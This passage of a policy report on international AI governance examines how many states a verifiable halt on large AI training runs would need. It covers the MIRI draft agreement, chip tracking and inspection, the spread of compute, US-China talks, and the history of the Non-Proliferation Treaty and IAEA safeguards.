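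The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch criticized the September call for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a German news agency, in a report carried by the Swiss site cash.ch, that politicians misunderstand the problem. He said they are losing control of the companies, and the technology is secondary. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, and the companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He argued that the EU and the American government could act today by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, with prison for executives and fines in the billions for their companies.

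Spielkamp has a point about the European Commission, whose president signed the call and which could enforce European rules without any new institution. His remedy is less certain under hacking laws, which usually require intent. Prosecutors would struggle to show intent for a break-in that no employee ordered. Penalties also come after the harm, whereas the call asks for tests before release. Enforcement by Brussels and Washington would still leave Barbados dependent on two governments its citizens cannot vote for. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to restrain the companies soon. For them, Spielkamp's criticism is a reason to spend the next year on European regulators and American prosecutors before turning to the other 165 or so governments.

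## Draft agreements to halt large training runs and the states they need

The governments that signed the September 2026 call for control wanted an institution that could verify limits on AI, but they did not specify what it would inspect or in which countries. Several research groups have drafted agreements that specify both. These can be used to estimate how many states an enforceable training halt would need, and so to test the coverage reason for engaging states outside the AI frontier.

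### Inside the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published in November 2025. They think AI far smarter than people would plausibly cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers can do so safely, which may take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will for this and propose working toward it in stages, starting with transparency.

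The founders, the United States and China, would at first be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, which acts only when all its members agree. The council approves surprise inspections, sets the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the agreement daily. Either government can veto that body's decisions. The council may invite other parties to its debates, but they cannot vote. Only council members pay for the regular budget, so a small state that joined would give up some freedom but would not have to pay the coalition.

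The draft measures training in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also ban further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, because developers have released many powerful models for download and nobody can recall them. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review, and could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing. A university in São Paulo would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments for a medium-sized experiment.

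These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by the middle of 2025. MIRI's researchers chose a low number because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do.

The draft also covers hardware, because a government could not enforce these limits on chips it did not know about. Within 120 days, each party must move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that it has declared and that inspectors can enter. It must update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models. The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits, since a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP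 and two years to reach 10²⁴.

### States that stay outside

The MIRI researchers argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures based on the gaps between countries' best models in 2025. A developer in a third country would have trouble catching up if the American and Chinese governments cut off its supply of chips.

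The researchers expect nearly every other state to follow the United States and China, because its leaders come to understand the danger or because the coalition offers security and access to AI infrastructure. States that refuse would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. They could also face sanctions, and if one of them worked towards superintelligence, coalition members could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Every party promises to help with such measures or at least not to obstruct them.

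Under this design, a halt can apply worldwide without every government's consent. A government that has no AI chips and cannot buy any is covered whether or not it signs. Denying chips works less well against a state that already has a large data centre, and not at all against one that makes them.

### Certification through trade

An older design gives ordinary trading states a larger role. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each state had the laws and regulators to enforce them, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments supervise airlines. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to send AI chips there.

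Each state that adopts the import ban gives other states a stronger reason to become certified. A country with many consumers and no data centres would therefore help to enforce the rules, whereas it contributes almost nothing to the MIRI draft. President Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call relies on the same kind of pressure. Certification also gives capacity-building a direct purpose, since a state without competent regulators would fail the audit. But the design covers only civilian AI and would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a product's designers had used a forbidden model.

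Work in 2026 has mostly built on MIRI's approach. *The Closing Window* (2026) adopts its training limits and chip tracking, then considers what would follow if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous system. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, and reach even small clusters that could run the dangerous one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so more states would be relevant.

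### What inspectors need from other governments

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the technical measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group concerned with human extinction. They divide enforcement into controlling newly made chips, preventing violations at sites inspectors already watch, and finding hidden chips. Each task needs help from different governments.

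Chip production is so concentrated that a few governments could make new chips traceable. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced printing machines. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States). TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of a halt is feasible today because, in the worst case, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

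The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have more leverage than their position in the MIRI draft suggests. Under the draft, any transfer of chip-making equipment needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The Dutch government would hand control of ASML's exports to the United States and China, and could reasonably ask for a seat on the council in return. Taiwan is harder to include because China claims it as its territory. The MIRI researchers suggest following the precedent of nuclear safeguards, where Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

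Chips also have to pass through other countries on the way to their buyers. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysian customs officers could help catch such shipments, and neither frontier state can easily replace them.

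Foreign inspectors have no right to enter a private data centre without the host government's permission. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Chips that report on their own use might eventually replace some on-site inspections, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative. Mechanisms that companies could deploy now are of limited use for a treaty.

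The United States also has leverage over foreign data centres that does not require a treaty with the host state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule on chips in foreign data centres that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

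The department may not enforce the rule, and even if it does, export licences would not be enough for a halt. China would hardly accept American companies' reports as proof that nobody was training a forbidden model in Malaysia. For both frontier states to trust that a site there was complying, the host would have to admit inspectors whom both accept. A treaty therefore needs more from host governments than an export-control policy does.

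Finding hidden chips depends on shared intelligence. Under the MIRI draft, intelligence and police agencies from several countries would combine satellite images, power consumption data, sales records and whistleblower reports. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite Epoch AI's attempt to catalogue the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips, but located only 15 per cent of the total because it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

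The table shows how hard the MIRI researchers judge each cluster is to find and how long it would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which training runs would be banned. The times assume, as the researchers do, that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision format.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
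| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be a challenge |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the rule in under two weeks, and satellites might not detect it. The host state holds permits, electricity bills and import records that might reveal it. The host state's help matters most in the first months of an agreement, before the parties have found the existing chips and begun tracking new ones, and in countries that already have many chips.

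### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips it makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Epoch AI's figures for large clusters in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI's data, has a similar split, with the EU as a whole under 5 per cent.

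*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute, sorts countries by whether their public cloud data centres have chips suited to training advanced models, chips suited only to running them, or none. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites an Oxford count of 32 countries that host such chips. Deloitte quotes a count of 34 from the same institute, 24 of them with chips suitable for training.

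These figures put limits on how many states are needed to reach a given share. Suppose that the 18 per cent outside the frontier states is spread over the other 32 hosts, and that none of them has more than China. The number of states needed is lowest if the 18 per cent is as concentrated as possible and highest if it is divided equally. An intermediate case is an uneven split in which the second-largest host has half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. All the counts include the United States and China.

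| Share of AI compute | Fewest states possible | Uneven split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| 95 per cent | 4 | 13 | 26 |
| 99 per cent | 4 | 28 | 33 |

The equal split is unrealistic. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation, and that Europe's major reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Reasonable estimates are therefore about five states for 90 per cent and a dozen for 95 per cent. On the older cluster data, the United States and China alone reach about 90 per cent.

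The compute data are least reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents but claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. A cluster's location also doesn't show who uses it, because customers rent chips remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese firms is in other countries. The Oxford counts cover only public cloud services, so they leave out private and government clusters, and companies have opened new sites since the counts were made.

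Even with perfect data, the percentage of the world's compute that an agreement covers would be a poor measure of safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so one per cent is 171,000 chips. A single developer that connected them all would reach MIRI's limit in less than two hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about a week. In practice the last one per cent is scattered among many owners and countries, which makes such a run much harder. But an agreement that covered 99 per cent of the world's compute could still fail if one of the remaining sites were large. Safety depends on whether any state outside the agreement has a cluster of a few thousand chips, so the count of 24 countries with training-grade compute is a better guide than the shares.

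The list of states with large amounts of compute will also change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. It predicts that states outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of the world's compute by the end of the decade. Many of these projects may be late or never open. Still, India, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of the September call, and a government is probably easier to persuade before it has spent billions on a data centre.

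### If training gets cheaper

The number of states a halt needs depends on how many chips a dangerous model requires. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Some advances arrive suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have saved about two years' worth of computation on its own. The MIRI draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient, which would restrict thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

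Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as training needed fewer chips. Governments could still track new chips from the factory, but a few racks in an ordinary building would be very hard to find. Coverage would then depend on police and regulators in nearly every country, including many countries that cannot now assess an AI model. Advocates of engaging all countries early could cite this as a reason to start now, since these skills take years to build.

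However, it also suggests that a halt might not work by then. The MIRI researchers warn that if efficiency kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. An early halt would need a few dozen states, while a late one might fail even if every government joined. The coverage reason is therefore a better argument for acting early and bringing in the present hosts quickly than for universal membership.

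### Starting small or founding wide

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used a formal model to argue that an international institution can reach deeper cooperation if it grows in steps. The states most willing to cooperate would found it and admit others later, in order of their willingness, instead of all states joining at once.

Suppose five states prefer limits of strength 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and changing the rules takes a two-thirds majority. If all five begin together with no limits, any increase needs four votes. The fourth-keenest state supports increases only up to 4, so the limits stop there. If the three keenest begin alone, two votes are enough and the limits rise to 8. When the other two then join, three of the five members prefer weaker limits, but that is too few to change them, so the limits stay at 8.

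This depends on the last two states joining an institution whose rules are much stricter than they would like, which they will do only if staying out is worse for them. The European single market could attract members by offering access to its customers. A training halt would have to rely on access to chips, which is why the MIRI draft denies them to non-members. The founders must also be able to enforce strict rules among themselves while other states remain free of them. In many kinds of cooperation, this only puts the founders at a disadvantage, but one dangerous model trained outside a halt could defeat its purpose.

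The order in which states would join is a bigger difficulty. Starting with the most willing states would mean Norway, Finland and others that signed the September call, and they have very few of the chips. The MIRI draft starts with the two states that have the most chips, but one of them is the United States, whose government in 2026 was among the most hostile to any global authority over AI. A coalition of willing states could still be useful if it included chip suppliers or large markets. The Netherlands signed the September call and is part of the chip supply chain, so it is the most valuable member of the small existing group.

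One argument for starting an agreement with many states is that a small start would give outsiders time to build data centres and buy chips. They would then demand more in return for joining, or could host companies that want to escape the rules. Late entrants would also be accepting terms that others wrote, which was Adan's objection to starting small. The well-known drawback of starting with many states is that rules become weaker when more members have a veto.

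That drawback is much smaller in a design like MIRI's. Other parties join without a vote on the council, so the United States and China could invite every state from the first day without weakening the rules. They would gain little legitimacy by doing so, since the new members would have obligations but no share in the decisions. Under this design, broad membership conflicts with strict rules only if the new members get real power. Advocates of engagement who want developing countries to have a say would have to accept some risk of weaker rules, or propose powers that do not include a veto, such as published inspection reports, rotating seats and a right of appeal.

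### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Sceptics of broad engagement expect the United States and China to settle the matter between themselves, and the two governments have begun to talk. Their presidents first discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), at follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two sides did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

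The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing, but changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In late September, during President Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promises the next exchange by November, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue and promises one in November. Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

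By mid-November the dialogue had started, but the channel did not seem to be working yet. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (12 November 2026) still calls the channel "proposed".

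Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits.

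None of the announced measures concerns chips, training thresholds or inspections. The two governments would have to go much further before they could found anything like MIRI's coalition, so sceptics cannot yet cite a bilateral agreement that would make other states unnecessary. They can still note that a new model prompted the discussions about an emergency channel, which began in May, four months before the September call, and that there is no sign that pressure from other states played a part.

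The bilateral channel would also leave out other states. Under the plan Bessent described, the United States and China would warn each other about serious incidents, but neither would have to warn Australia, even about an intrusion like the one into its health database.

### How many states a halt needs

A halt meant only to slow the race at the frontier would have to cover about 90 to 95 per cent of AI compute. Assuming the uneven split of compute among hosts, that means three to eleven hosts besides the United States and China. It would also need the main chip suppliers: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Japanese firms make many of the other machines and materials used in chipmaking. In total, seven to fifteen jurisdictions outside the frontier states would be enough, or fewer if some suppliers are also large hosts.

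A halt as strict as MIRI's would need the participation of every state with a cluster that could train a prohibited model. The Oxford count includes 22 non-frontier states with training-grade chips. Adding the four suppliers brings the total to at most 26, and adding the ten hosts with weaker chips brings it to at most 36. Unreported private clusters and new sites could add a few more, and transit states such as Malaysia and Singapore would have to share customs data if they were not already among the hosts. Coverage alone would still require engaging fewer than one in five of the world's non-frontier states.

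The case for engaging the remaining states, of which there are more than 150, has to rest on other grounds. Their votes matter little here, because the draft's institutions get their authority from the parties and don't need a General Assembly resolution. Compliance is mainly a reason to engage states that would have duties under the agreement, and most of those are already included for coverage. Pressure from the remaining states might help persuade Washington and Beijing to negotiate, though it has not visibly done so.

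Fairness matters more for a halt than for any of the diplomacy so far, because a halt would ask more of people than a summit declaration does. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could decide for decades what any laboratory in the world may train, and could deny chips to a country that refused. A hospital network in Ghana that wanted a larger medical model would depend on an exemption that either government could veto. Buchanan and Keohane's standard would require some way for people there to hold the council to account. Accountability also has a practical purpose, because a halt that lasts for decades has to outlive many governments, and a state that feels cheated today could have the spare electricity and willing investors to defy it in fifteen years.

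## Nuclear safeguards and what non-nuclear states were promised

Like the training halt that MIRI's researchers drafted, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives a few states a privilege that all the others renounce. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

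Advocates of an inspectorate for AI cite the IAEA more often than any other body, as Norway's prime minister did in September 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also matters to the argument for engagement because non-nuclear states have had more than fifty years to feel cheated by it, and their behaviour is the best available test of whether engagement improves compliance.

### Ireland's campaign

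Ireland had no nuclear weapons, no nuclear industry and no military allies when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning at the UN against the spread of nuclear weapons. In October 1958 he withdrew his first draft resolution because too many governments opposed it. He asked instead for a vote on one paragraph, which warned that more nuclear powers would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, but 44 delegations abstained, including the Western governments that Ireland most needed to persuade.

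The United States was then planning to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and one scheme would have put them on a fleet with crews from several countries. A ban on spreading the weapons might have ruled this out. In November 1960 the State Department was still complaining that Britain and other allies did not fully appreciate how the Irish proposal could restrict NATO. Aiken raised the subject every year, and in 1961 President Kennedy's new administration supported a stronger text calling for an international agreement.

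The Irish delegation won unanimity through careful drafting and some procedural skill. Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, reported to Dublin that the delegation had shown the draft to the main governments on both sides before the session. It moved the mention of inspection out of the operative part of the text to suit the Soviet Union, and left out American weapons stationed in allied countries to suit NATO. France would still have abstained, so Peru's delegate proposed that the committee approve the resolution without a vote. A rival Swedish resolution that raised the stationing of weapons directly passed in committee by 57 votes to 12, with the United States and Britain among the opponents.

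Aiken's campaign is good evidence that a small state can put a danger on the international agenda, but weaker evidence that it can change a superpower's position. The strong version passed only after the United States had changed its mind, and Aiken thought the superpowers' agreement mattered most. Opponents in the Irish parliament had argued that a tiny country should leave such questions to the great powers. Aiken ignored them for four years, but once the negotiations began he left the details to the states that had nuclear industries. Ireland was the first country to sign the treaty, in 1968, according to its Department of Foreign Affairs.

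### The terms of the bargain

The treaty was negotiated in Geneva by a committee of eighteen nations, eight of them outside the two Cold War alliances, including India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of the text. According to the internal history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they had tentatively agreed on Articles I and II by December 1966. These articles forbid nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons and forbid other parties to receive or make them. The Americans had not consulted their allies on the wording, and the West German chancellor publicly attacked the chief American negotiator.

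Non-nuclear governments then bargained over the remaining articles. The table sets their main requests beside the final terms.

| Subject | What non-nuclear states asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection (Article III)** | Inspection of civilian plants in every country | Compulsory inspection in non-nuclear states only |
| **Peaceful technology (Article IV)** | A "duty" on nuclear-weapon states to provide it | An "inalienable right" to develop it and a promise to "facilitate" exchange |
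| **Peaceful explosions (Article V)** | For Brazil, the right to develop its own devices | A promise that nuclear-weapon states would share the benefits, which came to nothing |
| **Disarmament (Article VI)** | Negotiations on named measures, including a test ban and an end to weapons production | Negotiations "in good faith", with no named measures or deadline |
| **Security** | A treaty pledge against nuclear attack or blackmail | A separate Security Council resolution on helping victims of nuclear attack |
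| **Duration (Article X)** | A right to leave if disarmament stalled, or a limited term | 25 years, then a majority decision on extension |
| **Review (Article VIII)** | Regular conferences to check on progress | A conference after five years, with more if a majority wanted them |

Inspection caused the longest dispute. Several West European countries already accepted inspection by Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body. The Soviet Union rejected this because it meant allies inspecting one another. The Euratom countries feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that France, which would escape inspection as a nuclear power, would gain a commercial advantage. Canada and many others thought it discriminatory to exempt the nuclear powers. Because the Soviet Union refused any inspection on its own territory, the United States asked Britain to join it in voluntarily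 opening civilian plants to inspection. The United States also pointed out that a host government could veto individual inspectors. The final version of the article lets states make their agreements with the IAEA as a group, which preserved Euratom.

The superpowers were least generous with money. In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister proposed that they sell nuclear fuel to non-nuclear states below the market price and put part of the payments into a UN fund for developing countries. American officials thought this was too much to pay for signatures, and the Soviet Union also disliked the proposal. Sixty years later, the UN's proposed fund for AI capacity has also struggled to find governments willing to contribute.

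Mexico contributed more to the treaty than any other state outside the two alliances. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, credits it with the first draft of Article VI and with Article VII, which protects the right to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. Sweden later strengthened Article VI with an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament. Declassified American memoranda describe a fear among non-nuclear states "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and Burr finds that both superpowers accepted the Mexican proposals mainly to win those states' support. To avoid losing votes, the superpowers kept accepting changes after they presented their draft. This is stronger evidence than anything in AI diplomacy so far that the need for votes is a reason to engage such states.

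The nuclear powers wanted the votes of non-nuclear states, but there were limits to the security assurances they would give in return. The Soviet premier offered to include in the treaty a promise that nuclear powers would never use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. The offer appealed to non-aligned governments, but the Americans refused it because it would have excluded allies that hosted their weapons. India wanted protection against China, but Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told his Soviet counterpart that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to have India sign.

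The 25-year term came from America's allies. Both superpowers had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and Japan suggested letting a party leave if there was no progress on disarmament within five years, and Rusk replied that the Soviet Union would never agree. In the final negotiations, Italy, West Germany and other West European states insisted on the fixed term, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The treaty would have achieved little without these states, which had advanced industries and in some cases could have built a bomb.

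The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India, Brazil and Argentina stayed out. According to García Robles's report to his government, *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (1968), Brazilian and Argentine diplomats told Mexico's ambassador that they recognised the treaty's value but could not accept its ban on peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Inspectors and hidden plants

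The IAEA opened in 1957 and was already inspecting individual reactors in the early 1960s, so the treaty could rely on its inspectors, but it required a new kind of agreement. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the IAEA's members worked out by 1971, a non-nuclear state declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants. The state also keeps accounts of all the material it produces, moves or uses. Inspectors check these accounts by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras record what happens between visits.

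Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a state cannot explain a discrepancy in its nuclear material accounts, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The board can also suspend technical help, but the agency has no force of its own.

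Iraq exploited a serious gap in this system. Routine inspectors checked what Iraq declared and had little practical means of looking for anything else. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

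In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. A state that adopts it declares its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and relevant research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can look for undeclared activities at declared sites, and often elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces with cloth and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. The protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 states have brought it into force, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria have not. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in 2021. In 2026 the Arms Control Association, an American research group, was still asking the treaty's members to call for universal adoption.

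The history partly supports the lead-time premise. The treaty entered into force twelve years after the first Irish vote, and the Additional Protocol came nearly thirty years after that. The superpowers bargained much faster, with less than two years between their breakthrough in late 1966 and the signing in July 1968. Inspection methods took far longer to develop than a political agreement, and the biggest improvement came after a failure.

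The IAEA also gives developing countries technical help, the closest nuclear equivalent to the capacity-building they ask for in AI. Its experts train radiotherapy staff, breed crops by irradiating seeds and control insect pests by releasing sterilised males. About 150 countries receive some help each year. Inspections have a guaranteed budget that all members pay into, but most technical help depends on a voluntary fund of roughly €90 million a year. Developing countries have long complained about this difference.

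### Promises under strain

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, met in London to agree on tighter export rules, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. None of the founders was a developing country, although Brazil, Mexico and South Africa have since joined. Governments that bought nuclear technology complained that a cartel was rewriting Article IV without them, and they had a case. Burr shows that Washington had publicly treated even plutonium reprocessing as a legitimate peaceful use under inspection, while working with allies to restrict exports of sensitive technology. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their rule against selling to states that do not accept full inspection, giving it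 the trade that non-nuclear states had joined the treaty to secure.

The nuclear states have a mixed record on their promise to disarm. By Burr's account, the American and Russian arsenals had fallen 85 per cent below their Cold War levels by 2018, but both countries were modernising what they kept. The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, and frustration with Article VI helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

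The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term expired in 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. Thomas Graham, the American diplomat who led the campaign for a permanent treaty, wrote in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that some developing countries had claimed it would lapse. He argued that the text did not support this. Many non-nuclear states thought a periodic vote was their only leverage over the nuclear powers. The Acronym Institute observes that they both wanted and feared this leverage, because most of them also needed the treaty for their own security. Voting against extension could have let a neighbour build a bomb.

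Canada and South Africa did much to win over the mostly non-aligned governments that had opposed a permanent treaty. Selezneva (2025) describes the two countries as a bridge between these governments and the nuclear-weapon states. The parties agreed a package that included stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles with a 1996 target for a test ban, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mattered to Arab governments. They then extended the treaty without a vote. The decision, reprinted by America's Best History, declares only that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension, so opponents did not have to endorse it.

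Non-nuclear states gave up their strongest formal leverage in exchange for promises, only some of which were kept. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. The Middle Eastern zone does not exist, and the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposed meeting to discuss it. The next two conferences also failed, the first time three in a row had done so (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The 1980 and 1990 conferences had also ended without a final declaration, and *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, attributes the 1990 failure partly to disputes over disarmament and a test ban.

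The eleventh NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the immediate obstacle was a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the document forward.

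The five nuclear-weapon states had meanwhile worked together to delete specific disarmament commitments. The first draft repeated a principle central to the 1995 bargain, that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of the weapons, but the last draft left it out. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) therefore blames the conference's collapse on the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament as well as on the war with Iran. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each got stuck on one regional dispute, which is a better explanation of the collapse. Many non-nuclear states were unhappy with the weakened text, but the available accounts suggest that most could have accepted it. Six of the strongest advocates of disarmament,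 including Brazil and Mexico, complained afterwards that non-nuclear states had shown far more flexibility than the nuclear powers.

### How much fairness explains

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations if they neglected their own. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British research group BASIC, similarly argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked duties as separate. These predictions may prove right, but so far non-nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain well, despite complaining about the other side for half a century. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

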